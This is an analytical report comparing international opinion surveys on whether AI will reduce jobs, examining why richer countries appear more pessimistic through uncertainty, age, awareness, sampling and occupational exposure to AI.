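Nigeria is low on both GDP per person and the share of people who expect fewer jobs, while the United States and Australia are high on both. Among high-income countries, though, the two measures are only loosely related. Greece's GDP per person is less than a third of that of the United States, yet its people are nearly as pessimistic. Japan is richer than Greece, but the share expecting fewer jobs is 19 percentage points lower there. Hungary and Greece differ by 18 points on this question even though they are about equally rich.

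South Korea and Australia tie for first place at 76%, although South Korea's GDP per person is less than half that of the United States. Japan is lowest among the high-income countries at 49%, and this 27-point gap is the same size as the one between the United States and Mexico.

Awareness of AI is no better at predicting which of the richer countries expect job losses. Of five richer countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people in Japan had heard the most about AI, followed by those in France, the United States, Greece and South Korea. A year later, their expectations of job loss ran in almost the reverse order. Australia breaks this pattern, since АПН lists it among nine countries where more than half of adults have heard a lot about AI. With so few countries, the reversal may well be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that richer publics are more pessimistic because they hear more about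 AI.

### How much of the gap is uncertainty?

More than 35% of people answered "not sure" in Kenya, Thailand, the Philippines, Colombia, Malaysia, Sri Lanka, India and Mexico, all middle-income countries. The median across the 37 countries was 25%, and the United States figure was 14%.

SinEmbargo's *Mexicanos ven en la IA una amenaza mayor para el empleo* (2026) reports that 44% of Mexicans expected fewer jobs, 9% expected more and 36% didn't know. The remaining 11% expected little difference or gave no answer. If people who didn't know are excluded, the share expecting fewer jobs is 69% in Mexico (44 out of 64) and 83% in the United States (71 out of 86). This reduces the gap between the two countries from 27 points to 14.

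If only 14% of Mexicans had been unsure, as in the United States, and the additional people with an opinion had split the same way as those who gave one, 59% would have expected fewer jobs. So about 15 points of the 27-point gap come from uncertainty and about 12 from a difference in opinion.

The not-sure share is 22 points higher in Mexico, and those extra people might not have divided like people with a view. But even if all of them had expected fewer jobs, the Mexican figure would be 66%, still five points below the American one. Some of the gap must therefore come from differences in what people think AI will do. Among people with a view, 14% of Mexicans expected AI to create jobs, compared with 6% of Americans.

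The next table repeats the calculation for other pairs of countries. Where the share of people who answered "not sure" isn't known, the other answers still give a minimum for the gap.

| Pair of countries | Published gap, points | Gap among people with a view, points |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Mexico | 27 | 14 |
| United States and Hungary | 21 | 14 |
| Hungary and Mexico | 6 | 0 |
| Australia and Mexico | 32 | 7 or more |
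| United States and Nigeria | 45 | 33 or more |
| Mexico and Nigeria | 18 | 19 or more |

Australia's minimum is very cautious because it assumes that no Australian was unsure, which would make the published 76% the share among people with a view. If Australians were unsure at the same rate as Americans, that share would be 88% and the gap with Mexico would be about 20 points.

In Nigeria, 53% of people expected either more jobs or fewer, so at least that many had a view. The 26% who expected fewer jobs are therefore at most 49% of those with a view. If some Nigerians expected little difference, as some surely did, that share is lower and the gap with the United States is wider.

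Unsure respondents therefore explain the gap between some countries but not others. Hungarians and Mexicans with a view are equally pessimistic, although Hungary is a high-income country and Mexico is not. The published gap between them arises entirely because more Mexicans are unsure. Nigerians with a view are more hopeful than either, and leaving out the unsure widens the difference between Nigeria and Mexico.

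Colombia may be closer to the rich countries than its published figure suggests. Nacinovich (2026), in *El contundente pronóstico de los jóvenes*, reports that of the Latin American countries surveyed, only Brazil had a lower share than Mexico of people expecting fewer jobs. Colombia's share must therefore be at least 44%. More than 35% of Colombians were unsure, so at least two thirds of those with a view expected fewer jobs. In France the figure would be 70% if the same share of people were unsure as in the United States.

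The published percentages are still correct. They show what share of people in a country expect job losses, which may be useful to a politician estimating how many voters will demand protection from AI. The recalculated figures are better for judging whether people in two countries think differently, although "not sure" may be a considered answer to a question about the next 20 years, on which economists disagree.

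People who are unsure how AI will affect jobs may still worry about it. In the Philippines, "not sure" was the most common answer in Pew's survey, yet *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) found more worry about AI taking over jobs there than in any of the 28 other countries studied.

### Income, education and age inside countries

TechSpot reports a smaller version of the gap between rich and poor countries within many middle-income countries. Richer and better-educated people there are more likely to expect fewer jobs, in large part because others are more often unsure. The difference between a lawyer and a street vendor in Bogotá may therefore resemble the difference between the United States and Mexico, with the lawyer more likely to have a view and perhaps also more likely to be pessimistic.

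Differences in schooling are unlikely to explain the whole 27-point gap between Mexico and the United States. If better-educated Mexicans were 20 points more likely than others to expect fewer jobs (an invented figure), and half of all adults were in the better-educated group, raising that half to nine in ten would add 0.4 × 20, or eight points, to the national figure. The difference between the two groups would have to be more than three times as large to account for the whole gap, and then hardly any less-educated Mexicans could expect job losses.

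Younger Mexicans were more likely than older ones to expect fewer jobs (51% of those aged 18 to 34, compared with 30% of those aged 50 and over). According to Nacinovich, this age gap was the fourth widest of the 37 countries and three times the American one. Younger Mexicans were also far more likely to have heard a lot about AI (39% compared with 6%).

Nacinovich concludes that being better informed makes people's fear of losing their jobs more precise, but the figures don't support such a specific claim. Young and old Mexicans also differ in schooling, internet use and how many working years they have left. The age gap could also come mostly from differences in how many people are unsure. If people with a view were equally pessimistic at every age, 26% of young Mexicans and 56% of older ones would have to be unsure to produce the published figures. The 56% is plausible because only 6%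 of the older group had heard a lot about AI.

The gap between the United States and Mexico is therefore much narrower among young people. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the American figures.

| % expecting fewer jobs, 2026 | United States | Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults (18–29 in the US, 18–34 in Mexico) | 73 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 72 | 30 (all aged 50 and over) |
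| Ages 65 and over | 63 | 30 (all aged 50 and over) |

The difference is about 22 points among young adults and between 33 and 42 points among people aged 50 and over. Mexico also has a younger population than the United States, which raises its national figure. If Mexico had the same age structure as the United States, it would look less pessimistic and the gap between the countries would be wider.

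Young people are the most pessimistic age group in a number of other countries too, TechSpot reports.

Differences between men and women are harder to interpret. In many of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, women had heard less about AI than men, and in many they were more concerned about it. Lower awareness should lead more women to answer "not sure", while greater concern might lead more of them to answer "fewer jobs". So women could appear no more pessimistic than men about jobs in a country where, among people with a view, women are much more pessimistic. A comparison that leaves out unsure respondents would be especially useful here.

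### The gap between rich and poor people

Pew also asked whether AI would widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor. In every country, more people expected the gap to widen than to narrow, according to АПН, and the five countries where this fear was most common were all high-income and among the most pessimistic about jobs.

| % expecting AI to lead to... | Fewer jobs | A wider gap between rich and poor | Difference, points |
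|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Australia | 76 | 52 | 24 |
| United States | 71 | 46 | 25 |
| Greece | 68 | 42 | 26 |
| Canada | 61 | 41 | 20 |
| Mexico | 44 | 13 | 31 |

In the five rich countries, fear of inequality is 20 to 26 percentage points less common than the expectation of job loss. Fear of inequality is much rarer in Mexico. According to Nacinovich, 13% of Mexicans expected AI to increase inequality, 5% expected it to reduce inequality and 48% were unsure. Most of the remaining third presumably thought AI would make little difference.

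Uncertainty explains less of the difference between the two countries on inequality than on jobs. Among Mexicans with a view, 13 out of 52, or 25%, expected more inequality. Among Americans with a view, the share is at least 46%, and higher if any were unsure. At least 21 of the 33 points between the countries therefore remain, or about two thirds, compared with half for jobs. Excluding people who were unsure also increases the contrast within Mexico, where 69% of those with a view expected fewer jobs but only 25% expected more inequality.

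The two beliefs are compatible. A Mexican who thinks AI will replace bank staff and accountants, whose pay is well above average, could expect fewer jobs without expecting a wider gap between rich and poor. Others may think the gap is already so wide that AI can hardly change it.

Fear of inequality isn't confined to rich countries. Pakistan had the highest share of people expecting AI to narrow the gap, at 24%, while in most countries this share was no more than 10%. But even more Pakistanis expected AI to widen the gap, so at least a quarter did, about twice the share in Mexico. In total, at least 49% of Pakistanis expected AI to change the gap, compared with 18% of Mexicans.

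### Concern about AI in daily life

Lippert and her colleagues titled one chapter "Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries". General concern about AI in daily life fits that description less well than the two economic questions do. It was highest in Australia (53%), followed by the United States and middle-income Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%).

Across the 37 countries, a median of 37% of people were more concerned than excited, and a median of 41% were equally concerned and excited. A year earlier the medians were 34% and 42%, but Pew Research Center surveyed only 25 countries that year. Adding 12 countries could raise the first median by three points even if nobody's opinion changed.

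Older people were still more likely than younger people to be concerned about AI in daily life, whereas the young are often more pessimistic about jobs. However, according to АПН, concern has recently grown mainly among the young, most noticeably in Poland, Sweden, Brazil, Japan and Australia. If this continues, the two age patterns may become more alike, as they already have in the United States.

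Brazil and South Korea are near opposites. Fewer than 44% of Brazilians expected job losses, but more than half were mainly concerned about AI. At least 8% of Brazilians must therefore be mainly concerned without expecting fewer jobs, and the real share is probably much higher. They are worried about something other than employment, such as fraud, fake videos or AI's effect on elections.

South Koreans expect economic harm, but Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) noted that they were the least concerned public in Pew's 2025 survey. In 2026, 21% of South Koreans were more excited than concerned, compared with 9% of Americans.

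Press accounts differ on whether more South Koreans were excited than concerned in 2026. АПН lists South Korea, Israel, Ghana, Nigeria and Bangladesh as countries where excitement was more common than concern, while TechSpot names only Israel. TechSpot may have left out countries where the difference was too small to be statistically significant. If so, about a fifth of South Koreans were mainly concerned.

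Most South Koreans said in 2025 that they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and only 21% were mainly excited in 2026. Many South Koreans probably expect benefits outside work, such as better medical care, that offset some of the harm they expect to jobs. Americans who expect the same harm to jobs seem to expect fewer of these benefits.

South Korea's pessimism about jobs is also puzzling because relatively few of its jobs are exposed to generative AI. Seoul Shinmun's *AI가 바꿀 일자리, 한국은 3개 중 1개…34개국 중 꼴찌권* (2026) puts the share at 34.2%, the second-lowest among 34 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The newspaper attributes this to the country's large manufacturing sector and the amount of repetitive work people do there. If occupational exposure were the main reason some rich countries are more pessimistic than others, South Korea should be among the least pessimistic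 of the high-income countries.

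## Surveys in which the gap shrinks or reverses

Pew's respondents in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, as Lippert reported. Other pollsters have asked how worried people are about jobs, whether they expect AI to take their own job, and how they feel about AI in general. The two groups of countries hardly differ on some of these questions, and people in middle-income countries are far more pessimistic on one.

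### Worry about jobs in general

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a network of research institutes that ask the same questions in many countries. In the latest round, they asked how worried people were that machines, computer programs and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. People answered on a five-point scale from "very worried" to "not at all worried", with a neutral midpoint.

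Bautista and colleagues analysed answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. On average, about 60% were very or somewhat worried. The share was about 82% in the Philippines, near the top of the range, and about 43% in Finland, near the bottom. Americans (68%) and Greeks were more worried than average, and Lithuanians were less worried.

Only three of the 29 countries (India, the Philippines and South Africa) are middle-income, so the survey is a poor test of whether people in richer countries worry more or less than others. It does show that people in a middle-income country can worry more than those in any of the 26 richer ones. The rich countries also differ a lot, with a gap of 25 points between the United States and Finland, nearly as wide as the 27-point gap between the United States and Mexico in Pew's survey. Timing may explain some of these differences, because the interviews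 ran from late 2022, when ChatGPT first appeared, to early 2026.

More than 35% of Filipinos told Pew they were not sure what AI would do to jobs, while about 82% told the ISSP they were worried. Even if the other 18% were all unsure, at least 17% of Filipino adults would be both unsure and worried. This figure is rough because the two surveys interviewed different people at different times. The two answers are compatible, since not knowing what will happen can itself cause worry.

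### How much depends on the country

Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in people's attitudes on the jobs question and two others, on driverless cars and robotic surgery. The rest was among people living in the same country.

They used a measure called the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

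It is 0 if every country has the same share of worried people, and 1 if everyone is worried in some countries and no one is worried in the others.

Suppose two countries are the same size, and 72% of people are worried in one and 48% in the other. Each worried person counts as 1 and everyone else as 0.

- The overall average is 0.60, and the total variance is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24.
- Each country's average is 0.12 away from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 0.12 squared, or 0.0144.
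- The intraclass correlation is 0.0144 ÷ 0.24, or 6%.

A gap of 24 points between two countries, which most people would call large, therefore produces a figure of only 6%. (Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which involves slightly different arithmetic but gives a similar result here.) If you picked two people at random from the same country, there would be about a 45% chance that only one of them was worried. If you picked one from each country, the chance would be about 51%.

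So the ISSP result doesn't contradict Pew's. By the same calculation, the gap between the United States and Mexico in the share expecting fewer jobs would give an intraclass correlation of about 7%. That low figure means nationality is a poor guide to what a particular Mexican or American thinks, but it doesn't make the difference between the national averages small or unimportant.

### Fear for one's own job

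S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) covers four countries, two of them high-income. In 2025 the company asked adult internet users whether they agreed that they were afraid of losing their job to AI one day.

| Country | World Bank class at the time | % agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| India | Middle income | 68 |
| South Korea | High income | 67 |
| China | Middle income | 47 |
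| United States | High income | 45 |

Each rich country had a result similar to that of a middle-income country, and the differences within each pair are too small to be meaningful with samples of 1,000 to 2,500. But 32% of Indians agreed "strongly", more than double the share in any of the other three countries.

Within countries, S&P Global found no evidence that household income was related to fear of job loss, and education made little difference. Age mattered more, but the pattern differed by country. In the United States, 55% of people aged 18 to 24 were afraid for their jobs, compared with 35% of those aged 55 and over. In China, 55% of the oldest group were afraid, and young adults felt less threatened than young Americans.

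Four countries are too few to say much about income. For its yearly AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in March and April in 32 countries, of which 20 were high-income and 12 middle-income. It asked people about their country's job market as well as their own jobs.

| % of respondents | AI will make the country's job market worse in 3–5 years | AI is likely to replace their current job within 5 years |
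|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 22 | 64 |
| India | 26 | 58 |
| China | 25 | 52 |
| South Africa | 41 | 46 |
| Mexico | 27 | 35 |
| South Korea | 55 | 40 |
| Japan | 31 | 36 |
| United States | 55 | 25 |
| Britain | 56 | 22 |
| Germany | 48 | 16 |
| *Median of the 12 middle-income countries* | *28* | *45.5* |
| *Median of the 20 high-income countries* | *48* | *23* |

People in richer countries are more pessimistic about the job market than people in middle-income countries, but less pessimistic about their own jobs. The gap between the medians, calculated from Ipsos's national figures, is about 20 points in each column. Argentina has the lowest figure for people's own jobs among the middle-income countries (32%), but this is still higher than the figure in 15 of the 20 high-income countries.

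Uncertainty explains part of the gap in Pew's survey, but not the gap in views of the job market in Ipsos's. In Thailand and Mexico, only about 3% of Ipsos's respondents didn't answer "better", "worse" or "the same", compared with about 9% in the United States.

In Thailand, 64% of people think AI will probably replace their current job, but only 22% expect it to make the job market worse. This may be because they expect to find other work. When Ipsos asked how AI would affect "my job", 54% of Thais said it would make it better and 9% said worse, so many of them evidently don't take "replace" to mean unemployment. People in some countries may also be more willing to call things "likely", whatever the question. The Ipsos figures are therefore better evidence of what people believe about their own jobs than of how frightened they are.

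In rich countries, people often see job loss as something that will happen to others. YouGov surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025, and between 45% and 66% of people in each expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created. Yet between 67% and 80% of those in work were not worried about their current job, and only 3% to 9% were very worried. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe a British participant in a trial of survey questions who was "not so worried for myself" but did worry about jobs for people early in their careers.

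YouGov's respondents were more worried about the future. In the four English-speaking countries, 33% to 36% were worried about AI's effect on their later careers, compared with 21% to 28% in the five Western European ones. Among people under 30 in the English-speaking countries, 40% to 49% were worried.

American workers have also become more worried since then. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of workers in Gallup's survey worried technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Over roughly the same period, the share of Americans telling Ipsos that AI would probably replace their job rose only from 24% to 25%. Perhaps people can grow more worried about a threat without thinking it more likely. However, the two pollsters also used different samples, and Gallup asked about technology in general rather than AI.

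### Optimism about AI in general

When pollsters ask about AI as a whole, people in richer countries are usually more pessimistic. Zhang and Johnson, in *AI becomes a top global concern*, describe a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. The poll asked whether AI would make society better or worse. On balance, views were most negative in the United States and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany, and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Nigerians also stood out as hopeful in Pew's survey, which asked different questions.

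Ipsos found a similar pattern. It asked about excitement and nervousness separately, so a person could report both, which makes it clearer where the difference lies.

| Median % agreeing, Ipsos 2026 | 20 high-income countries | 12 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 47 | 68 |
| AI products make me excited | 39.5 | 66.5 |
| AI products make me nervous | 50 | 48 |

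People in middle-income countries are much more excited about AI than people in rich countries, and about equally nervous. In India, 79% were excited and 63% nervous, so at least 42% were both. In Canada, 67% were nervous and only 26% excited. If Ipsos had made people choose between the two feelings, many nervous Indians would probably have chosen excitement, and India would have looked much calmer than it is.

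Lau and Nugroho report that Gallup, while testing its questions, first asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many rejected the choice, including an Indian participant who was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup's final questionnaire has a separate yes-or-no question for each feeling.

Its first results, from about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, came out in September 2026. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Gallup scientist Pablo Diego-Rosell told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and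 Malta also ranked near the top for worry, and Gallup called this the "Paradox of the Worried West".

The name fits Gallup's results better than "the worried rich" would. Singapore is among the richest countries, yet its people are far more optimistic than Americans, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). Egypt and Palestine are both middle-income. Diego-Rosell suggested that when people live with a lot of stress, some of it may affect how they feel about AI, though he added that Gallup's data can't show how much.

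He also said that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", which goes too far. In the Ipsos survey, 63% of Indians and 61% of Thais were nervous about AI, close to the 64% of Americans, while only 41% of Germans and 37% of Poles were. At the time, Gallup hadn't published results for India, and Diego-Rosell hadn't seen those for Germany or France.

The worried countries are better described as English-speaking than as rich. In the Ipsos survey, people were most nervous in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States, with Ireland and Britain close behind. YouGov found that 25% to 28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. All of these countries are rich, so income cannot explain much of the difference between them.

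*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five differently worded surveys of the United States. Negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all five, but the wording affects the size of each group. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of Americans chose it and only 9% gave a positive answer.

Gallup's figures for other countries need more careful reading because it asks only people who have heard of AI about their attitudes to it. Chalfant reports that majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their daily lives, but these are majorities of the people who had heard of it. Median awareness was 81%. In a country at that level, about 62% of the people who had heard of AI would have to be optimistic for these optimists to make up half of all adults.

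### Latin America since 2017

The studies so far compare countries at roughly one time. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) followed fear of automation in 16 mostly middle-income countries over six years, using 48,403 people's answers to Latinobarómetro, a regular opinion survey of Latin America. But the survey changed its question every time.

| Year | What people agreed or disagreed with | % agreeing |
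|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will destroy more jobs than they create | about 76 |
| 2018 | Robots could take their job or a family member's | 84 |
| 2020 | Robots will take away their workplace within 10 years | about 45 |
| 2023 | Robots will take their job in 10 years' time | about 47 |

The approximate figures come from the study's results for four groups of respondents. The table shows fear almost halving between 2018 and 2020, but Cremaschi and colleagues accept that a change in the question probably explains part of the fall. In 2018 people could agree if they thought a relative's job was at risk, while from 2020 the question covered only their own. Also, none of the roughly 12,000 respondents in 2018 strongly disagreed, compared with more than 12% in each of the later years. Latinobarómetro may have offered or recorded the answers differently that year.

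Only the 2020 and 2023 results can be compared fairly. Fear of job loss rose by only a couple of points between them, even though ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The question asked about "robots", which may have hidden a larger change, because people who had seen what chatbots can do may still have pictured factory machines.

The table also fits the idea that people everywhere find it easier to imagine job losses in general than the loss of their own job. About three quarters of Latin Americans expected machines to destroy more jobs than they created, while fewer than half expected to lose their own job to a machine. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two questions were asked six years apart and Ipsos found the opposite order in several of the same countries.

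Cremaschi and colleagues found that less-educated Latin Americans were more afraid of losing their jobs in nearly every country and year. In Pew's survey, by contrast, better-educated people in many middle-income countries were more likely to expect fewer jobs. One reason may be that less-educated people worry about their own jobs without having a view on the national economy. Another possible reason is that Cremaschi and colleagues included only people who had answered every question they used, which excluded many who were unsure. Pew's figures include unsure people, and this makes less-educated people look less pessimistic.

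Still, education was a poor predictor of people's answers. The researchers measured how much knowing each trait reduces uncertainty about a person's answer, with 0 meaning not at all. In 2023 the figure was 0.003 for education and 0.027 for country. Both are very low, but country was about ten times as informative as education. So although most of the variation in the ISSP result is within countries, familiar traits such as education, age or sex don't necessarily account for it.

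### Who answers online

Ipsos mostly uses online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys. In Sweden or South Korea, where almost everyone is online, a panel can resemble the population fairly well. In middle-income countries, panels over-represent people who live in cities, have more education and use the internet a lot. Comparing panels in rich and poorer countries therefore partly means comparing ordinary people in the rich ones with educated, urban internet users in the poorer ones.

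The difference is clearest in questions about knowledge. In the Ipsos survey, 89% of Indonesians said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the highest share in the 32 countries. A year earlier, 43% of Indonesians in Pew's national sample had heard nothing about AI, so at most 57% of adults could have had a good understanding of it. Awareness is unlikely to have grown enough in a year for the 89% figure to hold for the whole country.

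An online panel could overstate how many of a country's adults say they understand AI. Suppose 40% of adults are well connected and 90% of these say they understand AI, compared with 20% of everyone else. A panel made up only of well-connected people would give a figure of 90%, while a national sample would give 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20%, or 48%. Weighting can't fully correct this, because a pollster can count the panel's older or less-educated members more heavily but can't do the same for people missing from the panel, such as farmers who have never been online.

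Sampling doesn't fully explain the contrast. Japan had the highest share of people who had heard a lot about AI in Pew's 2025 survey (53%) and the lowest share claiming a good understanding of it in Ipsos's (48%). Almost all Japanese adults can be reached online, so the panel is unlikely to explain this. Japanese respondents may be more modest about what they know. Pew asked only how much people had heard about AI, although Futurism described the results as a link between a country's income and its "AI literacy". The link reverses when people rate their own understanding. The median share claiming a good understanding was 78% in Ipsos's middle-income countries and 69% in its high-income ones.

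Online panels probably exaggerate how excited middle-income countries are about AI, because they overrepresent better-educated people and heavy internet users, whom Pew found in 2025 to be more excited than others. They might also exaggerate people's fear for their own jobs, since office workers are more likely to be online and AI can do more of their work. S&P Global's figure of 68% for India covers only internet users. If half of Indian adults were offline (a hypothetical figure), the share of all adults afraid for their jobs could be anywhere from 34%, if nobody offline was afraid, to 84%, if everybody offline was.

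Widespread fear for one's own job in Latin America doesn't seem to be just a product of Ipsos's online panels. In 2023, between 40% and 46% of people in Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Brazil and Peru told Ipsos that AI would probably replace their job within five years, compared with 26% in the United States. In the same year, about 47% of Latinobarómetro's respondents, who included people in small towns and people with little education, expected robots to take their job. The comparison is rough because the two surveys' questions differ in their wording and time limits.

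Mexico is harder to explain. In Pew's national sample, far more Mexicans expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them. In the Ipsos survey, 27% expected AI to make the job market worse and 42% expected it to make it better. The Ipsos panel's bias toward people who are online should have made its results more pessimistic, because young Mexicans are more likely to be online and were more pessimistic than older ones in Pew's survey. The difference between the questions is a more likely reason. Pew asked about the number of jobs over 20 years, and Ipsos asked about the job market over three to five. A worker could expect AI to help her find better-paid work within five years and still expect her profession to be much smaller in 20.

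### The surveys compared

The last column shows which group of countries is more pessimistic, where the survey allows a comparison.

| Survey | Question | Sample | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Lippert) | Will AI lead to fewer jobs in the country over 20 years? | National samples, 37 countries | High-income countries more pessimistic |
| ISSP (Bautista and colleagues) | How worried are you that AI will take over many jobs within 10 years? | About 42,000 adults, 29 countries, only three of them middle-income | Unclear; the Philippines is highest |
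| Ipsos | Will AI make the job market better or worse? | Mostly online panels, 32 countries | High-income countries more pessimistic |
| Ipsos | Is AI likely to replace your current job within 5 years? | The same | Middle-income countries more pessimistic |
| Ipsos | Does AI make you nervous? | The same | Almost no gap |
| S&P Global | Are you afraid AI could someday eliminate your job? | Internet users, four countries | No consistent gap |
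| YouGov | Are you worried about AI's impact on your current job? | Workers in nine Western countries | No middle-income countries; most workers not worried |
| Gallup (Gault) | Which feelings do you have about AI? | About 1,000 people in each of 37 countries; attitudes only from those aware of AI | Many Western countries more worried, but Egypt and Palestine also negative |
| Public First (Zhang and Johnson) | Will AI make society better or worse? | More than 18,000 people, 15 countries | High-income countries generally more pessimistic |
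| Latinobarómetro (Cremaschi and colleagues) | Will robots take your job? (wording varies) | 48,403 people, 16 Latin American countries | No comparison by income class |

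## Why richer publics expect more job loss

More Australians than Mexicans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Australia is the richer country. That doesn't mean rich Australians are more pessimistic than poor ones. Inferring what individuals think from group averages is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

In the two invented countries below, "well-off" means earning more than a fixed amount, the same in both.

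| % expecting fewer jobs | Well-off people | Everyone else | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country (80% well-off) | 60 | 75 | 63 |
| Poorer country (20% well-off) | 30 | 45 | 42 |

The rich country is 21 points more pessimistic overall, yet in each country well-off people are 15 points less pessimistic than everyone else. Something about the rich country, such as its news or its job market, makes both groups 30 points more likely to expect job losses. Its larger share of well-off people lowers its total by nine points. Money makes people less pessimistic here, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude the opposite.

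Real surveys contain similar reversals. In 2026, Ipsos found less enthusiasm for AI in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, but people with higher incomes were the most positive about AI and the least nervous.

Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries in *Conditional Values*. In every country, optimism about science and technology in general was among the best predictors of whether a person thought AI was good for humanity. Yet the countries with the most favourable average view of AI, which the researchers describe as religious and traditional, were not especially optimistic about science. A trait that predicts people's views of AI within each country therefore does not necessarily explain differences between countries.

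One public can be more pessimistic than another for two reasons. It may contain more of the kinds of people who are pessimistic in every country (composition), or living in that country may make all kinds of people more pessimistic (context).

### How much awareness can explain

People in richer countries have heard more about AI, and TechSpot reports that people who have heard more are more pessimistic about jobs. Together these facts seem to explain why richer publics expect more job loss, but only if both differences are large enough.

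Let a be the share of a country's adults who have heard a lot about AI, and b the percentage of everyone else who expect fewer jobs. If people who have heard a lot are d points more likely to expect fewer jobs, then

country's percentage = b + a × d

If d is 15 points, an increase in awareness from 15% to 50%, roughly the difference between India and Germany, would raise a country's percentage by 0.35 × 15, or about five points. The gap between Mexico and the United States is 27 points, and the gap between Nigeria and Australia is 50.

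The 15-point figure is invented for illustration. Comparing age groups suggests larger values, if awareness is the only reason that young and old people differ in their expectations about jobs. Americans under 30 were 30 points more likely than those aged 65 and over to have heard a lot about AI in 2025, and 10 points more likely to expect fewer jobs in 2026. That implies a d of about 33. In Mexico, the same two gaps between young adults and people aged 50 and over were 33 and 21 points, which implies a d of about 64.

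| Assumed value of d, in points | Effect of raising awareness from 15% to 50% | Effect of raising Mexican awareness (19%) to the American level (47%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (invented) | 5 | 4 |
| 33 (from American age groups) | 12 | 9 |
| 64 (from Mexican age groups) | 22 | 18 |
| 69 (the most that is possible in Mexico) | 24 | 19 |

The last row assumes that every Mexican who has heard a lot about AI expects fewer jobs. Even then, raising Mexican awareness to the American level would leave eight of the 27 points unexplained. The row above it is almost as unrealistic, because it requires about 96% of well-informed Mexicans to expect fewer jobs. It also treats a difference between age groups as if it were the effect of awareness on individuals, which is an ecological fallacy. The true effect is probably closer to the estimates at the top of the table, and part of it would come from fewer people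 answering "not sure".

Some pairs of countries can be compared without assuming anything about d. South Koreans and Mexicans had heard about equally much about AI in 2025 (21% and 19% had heard a lot), but South Koreans were 32 points more likely to expect fewer jobs a year later. In 2026, according to АПН, 49% of Hungarians and 48% of Americans had heard a lot. Americans were 21 points more likely than Hungarians to expect fewer jobs.

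In countries where many people follow news about AI, those who don't may also pick up worries from those who do, an effect the formula leaves out. But Japan's high awareness and relatively low pessimism are evidence against this idea too.

### Exposed jobs

The explanation with the best data is that countries differ in how exposed their jobs are to AI. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) combined the ILO's scores for occupations with each country's employment figures to estimate exposure for 141 countries, from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. They suggest that exposure may explain why people in richer countries are less optimistic about AI.

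| Country | % expecting fewer jobs, 2026 | % who had heard a lot about AI, 2025 | Exposure of jobs to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 76 | 21 | no estimate |
| United States | 71 | 47 | 0.323 |
| Greece | 68 | 34 | 0.315 |
| Japan | 49 | 53 | 0.316 |
| Mexico | 44 | 19 | 0.264 |
| Philippines | under 50 | not surveyed | 0.252 |

The Philippine figure must be under 50% because "not sure" was the most common answer there.

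Mexico and the Philippines fit the explanation, since their jobs are less exposed to AI and fewer people expect losses. Greece and Japan don't fit it, because their exposure is nearly the same but the share of people expecting losses is 19 points higher in Greece. Across the seven high-income countries with both figures, exposure ranges only from 0.309 in Hungary to 0.329 in Britain, while the share expecting fewer jobs ranges from 49% to 76%. South Korea's public is tied for the most pessimistic, even though Seoul Shinmun reports that the country's jobs are among the least exposed in the OECD.

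Singapore also fits the pattern poorly, at least for general attitudes. Its exposure is almost the highest in the world (0.368), and about 74% of its workers have white-collar jobs, yet Economics Observatory describes it as wealthy and strongly optimistic about AI.

People's views of their own jobs match exposure even less closely. In an older Ipsos survey, *AI is making the world more nervous*, workers in Southeast Asia were the most likely to expect AI to disrupt their work and workers in Northern Europe the least likely, with differences of up to 50 percentage points. Exposure shows the opposite pattern, at 0.25 in Thailand and 0.33 in Sweden. Online panels exaggerate the contrast because they miss many Thai farmers, but this bias seems unlikely to explain all of it.

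An industry can also be more vulnerable than the national average. Murugan and colleagues point to call centres, which employ many people in India and the Philippines. They cite a study of one large call centre, where workers given generative AI resolved 15% more customer problems per hour. A Filipino whose cousin answers phones for an American bank has a specific reason to worry, even though farming and shop work keep the country's average exposure low. This may help explain why the Philippines had the most worried public in the ISSP survey.

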